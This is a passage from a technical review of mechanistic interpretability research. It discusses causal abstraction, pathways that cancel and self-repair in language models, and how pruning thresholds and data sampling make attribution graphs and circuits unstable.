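Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Using nonlinear pairings, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear pairings came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. However, the theorem guarantees only that a pairing exists, not that training will find it. For one algorithm on another task, the nonlinear pairings they trained never did better than about 50%.

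Linear pairings can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues combine two unrelated directions, one that tells inputs apart and one that changes the output. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and another makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Both phrases are singular, so both start at −0.5 on the second coordinate. A researcher treats the diagonal between the two coordinates as a single feature. Copying its value from "the woman" to "the man" moves the activations from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The experiment wrongly suggests that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

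They found such a feature in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and another for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. The carry feature controlled the answer when they swapped its values. But removing the plane that contained it lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left accuracy at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to make little use of that plane, though other components may have compensated for its removal.

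Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions, which use a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can use such a direction and still be faithful. Sutter and colleagues ask instead whether the two directions are related in the model's normal operation. This question is better but hard to answer from swaps alone. They also speculate that dictionary learning methods could merge two such directions into one feature. If so, transcoders might do the same, and the attribution graph would show a single node where the model has two unrelated quantities.

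Proponents of causal abstraction accept much of this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept even a contrived pairing as an implementation, because it lets researchers control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two answers agree. If the child really uses this procedure, the procedure should also work when arrows replace the faces. A good explanation should predict behaviour on inputs beyond those used to find it, which a lookup table tailored to the original inputs is unlikely to do.

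This reply keeps causal abstraction from being trivial, but it poses a difficulty for attribution graphs, because each graph covers only one prompt and cannot be tested on new inputs as it stands. Researchers can still test a graph on new interventions, or check whether the same features and connections explain related prompts.

An explanation can also score well because it is not specific. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. The hypothesis that the model adds all three in one step scored perfectly at every layer because it doesn't specify any intermediate sums. Hypotheses about which two numbers the model adds first were only partly accurate in the middle layers. Similarly, an attribution graph that leaves most of the computation to error nodes is unlikely to be wrong,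 but it explains little.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that matching an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient. They instead test whether two models work in the same way without specifying what that way is. They create variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task, then check whether the internal activations of one model's variants resemble those of the other model's variants as closely as they resemble each other. On a task with six known solutions, the test distinguished models that sort their input from models that count it. A local replacement model has the same activations as the original by construction, so using the test to compare the two on the prompt it was built for would reveal nothing. The test could be informative only without the error terms or after a perturbation.

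### Which correspondences hold

| In causal discovery | For an attribution graph | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have to infer the direction of arrows | The order of layers and positions fixes it | Fails |
| Sampling error hides weak dependences | Researchers calculate edges exactly, but learn the features from a finite sample | Partly holds |
| Each variable has noise of its own | The prompt determines every activation | Fails |
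| A pattern in the data reflects structure, not coincidence | Matching outputs reflect a shared mechanism, not coincidence | Holds |
| Exact coincidences have measure zero | Training searches for parameters that match | Fails |
| Several graphs fit the same data | Several circuits and algorithms fit the same network, and nobody can list them all | Partly holds |
| An intervention reveals a cause only if the effect is visible | Disabling a feature may change nothing because something else compensates | Holds |
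| A visible effect of an intervention shows a causal path | Changing a chosen direction may combine unrelated quantities | Partly holds |
| Cancelling pathways can hide an arrow | The weights show every route, but the total effect can still be close to zero | Partly holds |
| The analyst starts with meaningful variables and has measured all common causes | Training chooses the features, and error nodes hold what they miss | Fails |

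## Pathways that cancel inside networks and attribution graphs

Researchers calculate the edges of an attribution graph from weights, so they cannot miss an edge because a correlation vanishes, as the PC algorithm does in the thermostat example. But they also add up contributions, rank nodes by a summary score and leave out inactive features, and cancellation can hide or distort a mechanism at each of these steps.

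### Cancellation within one edge

An edge weight is a sum over every linear route from the source to the target. If the route through the residual stream contributes +2 and a route through an attention head contributes −2, the weight is 0 and the graph has no edge. This is correct for that prompt, since changing the source would not directly change the target with attention frozen. But the two features are still connected. If the head contributes −4 times its attention weight, and that weight is 0.5 on this prompt, then on another prompt where it is 0.25, the head contributes −1 and an edge of +1 appears.

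Researchers know every route and could in principle report each one separately, but there are far too many. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features at the same token and five layers apart have 13⁵ routes between them, or about 370,000, even without counting those that pass through other tokens. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish the part of an edge that stays in the residual stream from the part that passes through attention. Showing both totals would reveal the cancellation in the example above, but not cancellation between two attention heads.

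A cross-layer feature can also cancel itself, because an edge adds up everything the feature writes before the target's layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. It suggests that one cross-layer feature can represent both the original output and its correction. If a feature writes +1 in layer 5 and −1 in layer 6, its edge to a target that reads the stream at layer 6 is +1, but its edge to a similar target in any later layer is 0.

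### Cancellation between edges

Suppose that a feature S raises the answer's logit by 3 directly, but also activates a feature F, which lowers the logit by 3. Both routes appear in the graph. If the output has no other inputs and S is F's only source, each edge into the output has a normalised weight of 0.5, and the edge from S to F has a weight of 1. The influence of S is therefore 0.5 + (0.5 × 1) = 1, the highest possible score. Yet disabling S doesn't change the logit, because F becomes inactive too.

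PC might delete the arrow from S here, whereas the attribution graph keeps both routes. But Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant of the score that sets negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. With this variant, S still scores 1, but F scores 0 and pruning removes it. The graph then shows S raising the logit by 3 but doesn't show the opposing effect.

Researchers have to suppress S while holding F fixed to see the direct effect of S in the original model, just as they would have to hold the heating constant while opening the window. Ameisen and colleagues' usual intervention can hold F fixed unintentionally. They overwrite the MLP outputs in a range of layers with precomputed values, which prevents features inside the range from responding to the change in S. They then choose the range that lowers the answer's logit the most. When two routes cancel, this choice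 favours ranges that cut off the opposing route, so the reported effect can be large even if the full effect is close to zero.

Complete cancellation between features does not seem common. Ameisen and colleagues disabled every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, and in the examples they plotted, few pairs of features with a large implied influence showed no effect. However, they fixed the MLP outputs over three layers each time, which would have blocked some of the compensation they were looking for.

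### Suppression below a threshold

Cancellation can also keep a feature from becoming active. For example, Ameisen and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts and found that features for known entities suppress its "can't answer" features. Suppose the form of a question contributes +4 to a "can't answer" feature and the features for Michael Jordan contribute −5. The preactivation is −1, so the feature is inactive. An attribution graph normally contains only active features, so it omits this feature and the edges into it. A reader can see why the model says "basketball" but not why it answers instead of declining.

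This kind of cancellation does not need finely tuned parameters. Contributions of −4, −5 and −50 all leave the feature inactive, whereas the routes within an edge cancel only if they sum to exactly zero. The measure-zero argument therefore does not apply here, because the feature is inactive across a large volume of parameter space.

However, comparing prompts can reveal the suppression. Ameisen and colleagues paired questions about known and unknown entities, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. Without a known entity to suppress it, the feature in the example has a preactivation of 4 and becomes active, so researchers can add it to the Michael Jordan graph by hand. But they have to guess which contrast matters, and almost all of the transcoder's millions of features are inactive on any given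 prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tried, a more general search for features that would become active if researchers disabled just one other feature.

Examining the fixed weights between features instead of a single prompt does not solve the problem. Many large weights connect features that never interact in practice, so Ameisen and colleagues rescale each weight by how strongly the two features are active together. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, and the rescaled weight is zero. When they checked a sample of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens, large negative weights often connected features that never appeared together. We would expect this from inhibition, but also from unrelated features. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would coincide only about 1.5 times on average in that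 much text, with roughly a one in five chance of never coinciding.

### What happens when researchers remove a component

The best-known evidence that networks compensate comes from GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model answers "Mary", and three attention heads called name movers help copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight "backup" heads, which researchers identified when they first mapped the circuit, compensate for most of the loss.

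In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit if everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer might also disrupt later ones.

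Later layers compensated in two ways. Some attention layers contributed more, as layer 20 did when McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention in layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted this answer was disabled. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

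Because whole layers are large and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and used a million tokens of ordinary training text for several of their models. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not reach the output. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model they tested, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

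Part of the compensation comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate, using a rough measure, that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The local replacement model behind an attribution graph cannot reproduce this response because its normalisation denominators are frozen.

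Other compensation comes from components that oppose the removed head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified a head in GPT-2 Small that later papers describe as suppressing the token the model is about to predict. If another head stops promoting that token, there is less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons with a similar role. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

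### Erasure and backup look alike under ablation

Releasing a component's opposition and activating a backup can have the same effect on an ablation experiment, although the intact network works differently in each case. The following numbers adapt an example of Rushing and Nanda's:

| | Component's contribution | Responding part's contribution | Answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact model | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
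| Erasure, component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, component removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With either erasure or a backup, removing the component lowers the logit by 0.3, which understates its direct contribution of 1. But pathways cancel in normal operation only with erasure. If an active feature does the erasing, the attribution graph shows it with a negative edge. A backup contributes nothing on the original prompt, so it is missing from the graph, like a suppressed "can't answer" feature.

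Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is mostly erasure. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues shifted this signal in steps instead of deleting it, from its normal strength through a neutral midpoint to the value it would have for the opposite verdict. A backup triggered by failure would do nothing at first and then switch on, while a component that constantly opposes the signal would change in proportion to it.

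Of the 81 downstream units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these moved against the signal. The responses were close to linear, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. They could also partly predict the strength of a unit's response from the weights alone. They conclude that ablation releases an opposition that was already there. This is strong evidence against a simple switch for these units, but they tested only one task and selected units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so we can't infer from the 52 in 81 how common opposition is in the rest of the network.

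Gong and colleagues emphasise dormant backups instead. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measure that tests one component at a time in the intact model. To find backups, they measure how much a head's importance grows after they remove the name mover heads. In GPT-2 Small, this measure ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model (50% would be chance). The figure fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. The method needs only two runs per candidate head, but researchers must already know which components to remove.

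The two accounts can be reconciled. Ahmad and colleagues write a unit's contribution as a baseline plus a slope times the strength of the signal. Suppose the baseline is 1 and the slope is −1. At full strength, the unit's opposition to the signal exactly offsets its other inputs, so it contributes 1 − 1 = 0 and looks dormant. At the neutral midpoint, where the signal is 0, it contributes 1 and looks like a backup. In GPT-2 Small's name-moving circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed this straight-line rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

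However, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports evidence that backup and suppression depend on different inputs. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. They then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The backup heads no longer responded, but the suppressing heads still suppressed less. So at least some backup heads respond to changes that reach them indirectly.

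This is a problem for testing attribution graphs because much of the compensation takes place in attention heads. Both the graph and the perturbation tests freeze attention, so neither can show a backup head that responds by attending to a different word.

### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues looked for cancellation without removing anything. They measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposites. In the five model families with the effect, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If two neighbouring outputs are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

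The response differs across directions, which the average does not show. Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian of each layer to measure its response to small changes in the previous layer's output. Many of the directions that carried the most of that output had a response near −1, meaning that the next layer removed the change almost entirely. Another group had a response of about +0.5, meaning that the next layer strengthened the change. The opposition increased when they doubled the previous layer's output and weakened when they reduced it. It varied roughly linearly with the output, as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment.

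They suggest that the effect occurs because each layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the last group of digits, and the next layer would keep only one. This explanation fits their finding that corrections are most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, but they did not test it directly. The effect is absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, so self-repair cannot depend on it.

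Opposing vectors need not have opposing effects on the answer. A later layer may erase information that an earlier layer has already used, so the erased feature still mattered. Patrawala and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence for cancellation within the residual stream than for cancellation between a feature and the output.

### Missed causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) places backup heads in a broader class of causes that ablation tends to miss. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either one alone would have broken it, removing one rock at a time suggests that neither was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads and the Hydra effect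 as examples. Researchers can find a preempted cause by first removing the one that acted, but in overdetermination it isn't obvious which cause to remove first.

Neither case requires opposing effects. Suppose two features each add 4 to the log-odds of an answer that would otherwise have a probability of 50%. The probability is 98.2% with one feature and 99.97% with both, so removing either lowers it by less than 2 percentage points. An attribution graph shows both features, because it splits the logit into linear contributions, but it handles preemption badly, because the preempted cause may be inactive. Mueller also points out that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024, and that redundant components usually add to each other's effects, so each is detectable.

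Mueller's other concern is chains. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. The boulder both endangers the hiker and makes the hiker duck, and these two effects cancel. An attribution graph that showed only the chain boulder → ducking → survival would be badly misleading. The graph could omit the dangerous route if that route ran through an error node or fell below the pruning threshold.

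An effect is more likely to carry through a chain if every route from the first node to the last passes through the middle one, and if the first node can set the middle one to any of its values. Mueller considers the first condition unlikely to hold for single neurons or features, because information can take so many other routes. Every route does pass through the residual stream as a whole, but it is too large to interpret. Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

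However, keeping only nodes with a measurable effect on the answer can leave out parts of the mechanism. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M kept only such nodes, and its most interesting feature, which promotes the next item in a sequence, had no incoming edges. Mueller rebuilt the circuit with this feature as the target and found a chain of features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. To find redundant causes, Mueller suggests activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones, and using more varied prompts.

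### Does training produce cancellation?

Critics of causal faithfulness point out that influences cancel in regulated systems because something tunes the systems that way. Training also tunes a network, and the opposition between neighbouring layers appears to be one result. Patrawala and colleagues found no sign of this opposition in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, but it was visible by 21% and kept getting stronger. The architecture favours this opposition because layers can only add to the residual stream, so the direct way to remove something is to add its negative. Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative, in which later layers write at a larger scale and outweigh what earlier layers wrote.

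Training could also make whole pathways cancel. The training loss depends only on the model's output, so if a detail of the prompt should not affect the answer, training penalises the detail's total effect and not its effect along each pathway. When one pathway lets the detail affect the output, adding an opposing pathway can reduce the loss as much as removing the first, just as a thermostat can offset an open window by heating the room. If this argument is right, cancellation should occur for irrelevant details. The self-repair experiments did not test this because they concentrated on components that contribute strongly to the answer.

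The case against is strongest for self-repair. A model never loses a component in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would prepare it for the loss. One early explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They speculate that training updates sometimes break components by accident, which would favour robustness. Rushing and Nanda suspect that much self-repair is a by-product. The normalisation effect follows from the arithmetic, and other responses may occur only because ablation puts the model in an unnatural state.

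They also discuss a hypothesis that needs no special repair mechanism. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects whatever is still wrong. If an early head fails to copy the name, a later head does it. In support, they found heads that contribute less when the heads' own output is fed back to them, as if the task were already done. But some common types of head do not seem to have backups, including those that copy a continuation from earlier in the text, so the hypothesis can describe only part of the network.

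The compensation researchers measure is also inexact. It restores about 70% of the loss at the middle layers of one model, varies from token to token and sometimes overshoots. Steel's condition for guaranteed cancellation, that nothing scatters the parameters, also fails in networks, because training on random batches of text keeps moving the weights. Training therefore makes partial cancellation much more likely than coincidence would, but it gives little reason to expect pathways to sum to exactly zero. However, an imprecise balance is enough to silence a feature completely if it keeps the feature below its threshold.

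## Near-cancellation, pruning thresholds and unstable circuits

When pathways nearly cancel, the small effect that remains may be missed because it falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is a significance test in causal discovery and a pruning threshold in an attribution graph, where it removes nearly all of the calculated edges. Readers who treat the pruned graph as complete are assuming that nothing important falls below the threshold, which is similar to assuming strong faithfulness.

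### A small difference between two large numbers

Suppose a source affects a target by two routes with weights of +1.00 and −0.95, and each weight matches the original model to within 10%. The calculated net effect is +0.05. But the first weight could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.10 and the second from −1.045 to −0.855, so the net effect could be anywhere from −0.145 to +0.245, and even its sign is uncertain. If both routes were positive, the same errors would leave the total within 10% of its calculated value.

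If both routes belong to one edge, its weight of 0.05 will probably fall below the pruning threshold. If they run through different features, the graph keeps both, but a reader still can't tell whether the source raises or lowers the target.

The 10% margin here is an assumption. Ameisen and colleagues' reconstruction errors of 11.5% and 21.7% cover an MLP's whole output, but an edge depends on one direction within it, so they can't supply this margin. Suppose the MLP outputs (10, 1) and a later feature reads only the second number. Reconstructing the output as (10, 0) misses just 1% of its squared length but loses everything the feature reads, while reconstructing it as (7, 1) misses 9% and leaves the feature's input unchanged. Even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee correct weights if two inputs always agree in the training text.

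### What pruning removes

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG", to show the effect of the node threshold. The threshold is the share of total influence that the nodes remaining after pruning account for.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
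| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 82 nodes, more than the default graph contains, and increases completeness by 0.13. Other prompts may give different figures, but these show no natural cutoff. The researchers call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. The choice is at least reversible, since the full graph still exists and anyone can prune it again. In causal discovery, an analyst who wants to detect weaker correlations has to collect more data.

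Many small edges can add up to a large effect. Suppose pruning discards 250 edges into a feature, each of size 0.002. If they all have the same sign, they total 0.5, which could be as much as one strong edge. If their signs are random, they typically total only about 0.03. The pruned graph looks the same in both cases. Matching signs are likely when the transcoder has spread one concept over many similar features. Ameisen and colleagues group such features only after pruning, so a concept split into many weak features can disappear from a graph that would have kept it as a single feature.

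*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) tested how the choice of pruning thresholds affects attribution graphs for short factual prompts in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each graph was calculated once and then pruned in several ways, so all the differences came from the thresholds. One analysis compared strict, default and loose settings. Of the roughly 25,000 edges that survived at least one setting, only 625 (2.5%) survived all three. The default graph had about 6,800 edges, 11 times as many as the strict one. However, the 625 shared edges carried 78% of the total absolute edge weight, so the edges that depended on the setting were mostly weak.

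In another analysis, Parekh used nine settings, some of which kept few nodes but many edges, and others the reverse. Parekh compared pairs of graphs using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Parekh deliberately chose settings that differ, so the graphs of two analysts with similar habits would probably overlap more.

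The edges that survive every setting matter to the model. Parekh replaced the activations of their nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as replacing all the nodes from any setting did, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes. But the number of settings an edge survived correlated only weakly (0.29) with the effect of ablation, so stability is a rough guide to importance.

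### How much circuits vary with the data and the method

Most research on instability concerns circuits for a whole task rather than a single prompt. The nodes in these circuits are usually attention heads and MLPs, and researchers choose the edges by averaging scores over many prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats such a circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies.

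They first measured the causal score of every edge in GPT-2 Small on each of a set of prompts like the one about Mary and John. An edge's score on a prompt is the change in the model's output between a normal run and a run where the edge carries the value it would have on a corrupted version of the prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean.

Each score is exact for its pair of prompts, so the spread reflects real differences in how much the edge matters from prompt to prompt, not measurement error. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.5 ÷ √100, or 5% of the mean. But an edge whose average lies within a few per cent of the cut-off can still fall on either side of it.

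Exact scores require separate runs for every edge, so researchers usually approximate them. Edge attribution patching assumes that the output responds linearly and multiplies the difference between an edge's two values by the gradient of the output. The standard deviation of these approximate scores often exceeded their mean. More prompts would average out the extra spread, but not any consistent error in the linear approximation.

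Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole discovery procedure on altered data, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three tasks. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
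| Generating new datasets for the same task | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits most, even though it adds no new prompts. Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But the circuits also differed in quality, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the data. On the task with two names, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits had an error of 66% after resampling and 16% after paraphrasing. One resampling result is also trivial, because GPT-2 Small's circuit for subject-verb agreement had only one edge, which was the same every time. Excluding this result lowers the average Jaccard index for resampling to 0.50.

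Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could have a larger effect. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model, and these shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). One setting took the median of the scores and gave excluded edges values from corrupted prompts, while the other summed the scores and gave excluded edges average values. The circuits were about equally accurate, with errors of 20% and 19%. On the task with two names, circuits of nine and six edges from different settings shared one edge. This is weaker evidence of rival explanations, because the output of at least one of the circuits differed from the model's on 69% of prompts.

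The Jaccard index also treats all edges alike, and a single differing edge lowers it sharply when circuits are small. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score only 0.75. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. They recommend that researchers always report how much a circuit changes under resampling, and test other settings and ways of corrupting the prompts.

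### Which kinds of instability more data can reduce

Larger samples reduce sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that larger datasets gave more consistent circuits in vision models. Better scoring also helps. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) improved a popular method that averages gradients at several steps between the corrupted prompt and the original. The older method weights every step equally, even if an activation changes mostly during one of them. Their version weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least about as much with the new method as with the old one, and often more.

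Neither remedy helps in choosing a threshold. Recomputing an attribution graph with the same transcoder gives the same edges, so no amount of data would remove the differences between Parekh's graphs.

Both problems affect task circuits, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared them for the two-name task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit, and turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers dominate and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the random sample of prompts lowered this rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by 14 points.

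The median pair of Mahale's circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, but this partly reflects their sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contained every edge of a 10-edge one, their index would be 0.001. In a fairer comparison, between circuits of equal size and only on whether early, middle or late layers dominate, 27% of pairs still differed. This is a serious disagreement about where in the model the computation happens, although it comes from one model and one task.

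Some instability may also reflect real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. With more prompts, an average over both templates would become stable, but it would be a mixture that might not describe how the model handles either template.

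### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) question the inference that circuits with different edges perform different computations. They used a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, repeating each extraction three times with new words.

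Circuits for equally common words had average Jaccard indices of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model. Circuits for words from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less. To test whether this was because the models process rare and common words differently, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in every band and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from their own band, but the improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three repetitions, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to every band.

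The researchers conclude that the discovery algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that their tests detected the difference. In the main experiment, moving one threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but the benefit to other bands, relative to the edges' own band, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. A conclusion about what a circuit does can therefore hold even when the choice of threshold greatly changes the circuit.

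Mahale reaches a different conclusion by comparing circuits' answers prompt by prompt. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.015. Some disagreement is expected because a third of the circuits had just ten edges and gave the right answer about half the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate, so their few errors fell on mostly different prompts. Makou and colleagues' main test can't detect this because it compares average accuracy, although they also swapped internal activations between frequency bands and found them interchangeable. Their circuits connect whole components, so their results leave open whether circuits made of features, like those in attribution graphs, are also interchangeable.

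### Leaving unstable connections undecided

Conservative PC marks a triple of variables as ambiguous when different conditioning sets point to different arrow directions. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do something similar for components of a network. They run a discovery algorithm 1,000 times, each time deleting a random part of the dataset. In their default setting for image models, each example has a 60% chance of deletion. They include a component if they are confident that its probability of selection exceeds 95%, and exclude it if they are confident that its probability of being left out exceeds 95%. They leave the rest undecided and omit them from the circuit.

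They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions would stay the same after a limited number of additions, removals or replacements in the dataset. If p is the probability of deletion and τ the required level of agreement, that number is

log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. A guarantee against 59 changes, the largest Anani and colleagues report, would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run at the same τ.

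On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer edges. In an image model, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% while the share of components in the circuit fell from 70% to 34%. But the image accuracy figures are not evidence that a circuit matches the original model, because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult images, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time.

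Stable decisions can also be wrong. With 100 observations from the room where the heating slightly overcompensates, a test usually misses the 0.07 correlation between window and temperature. Tests on random subsets of the data would usually miss it too, so a vote among them would tend to repeat the error. Anani and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers changes to the dataset, but not a different cut-off or a bias in the discovery algorithm.

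Leaving out every undecided edge can also break a circuit when the network has interchangeable routes. Suppose any one of three edges is enough to complete a circuit, and the algorithm keeps one of them at random. Each edge appears in a third of the runs, so a strict vote across runs excludes all three and breaks the circuit. Makou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99%. Showing undecided edges as undecided is therefore safer than deleting them.

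Parekh does this for attribution graphs by separating the edges that survive every pruning setting from those that survive at least half, and classes the rest as noise. However, an edge that survives only loose thresholds may be weak rather than false. Varying the thresholds also wouldn't show that the sign of the edge with routes of +1.00 and −0.95 is in doubt, because every setting uses the same calculated weights. To test the sign, researchers would have to vary the weights themselves, for instance by retraining the transcoder.

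## Sparse models that reach the same output by a different route

Transcoder training favours sparse solutions that fit the data, whether or not the original network computes its output that way. Causal discovery has a similar weakness. In the thermostat example, methods that look for the simplest graph choose the collider, which has two arrows, over the true graph, which has three.

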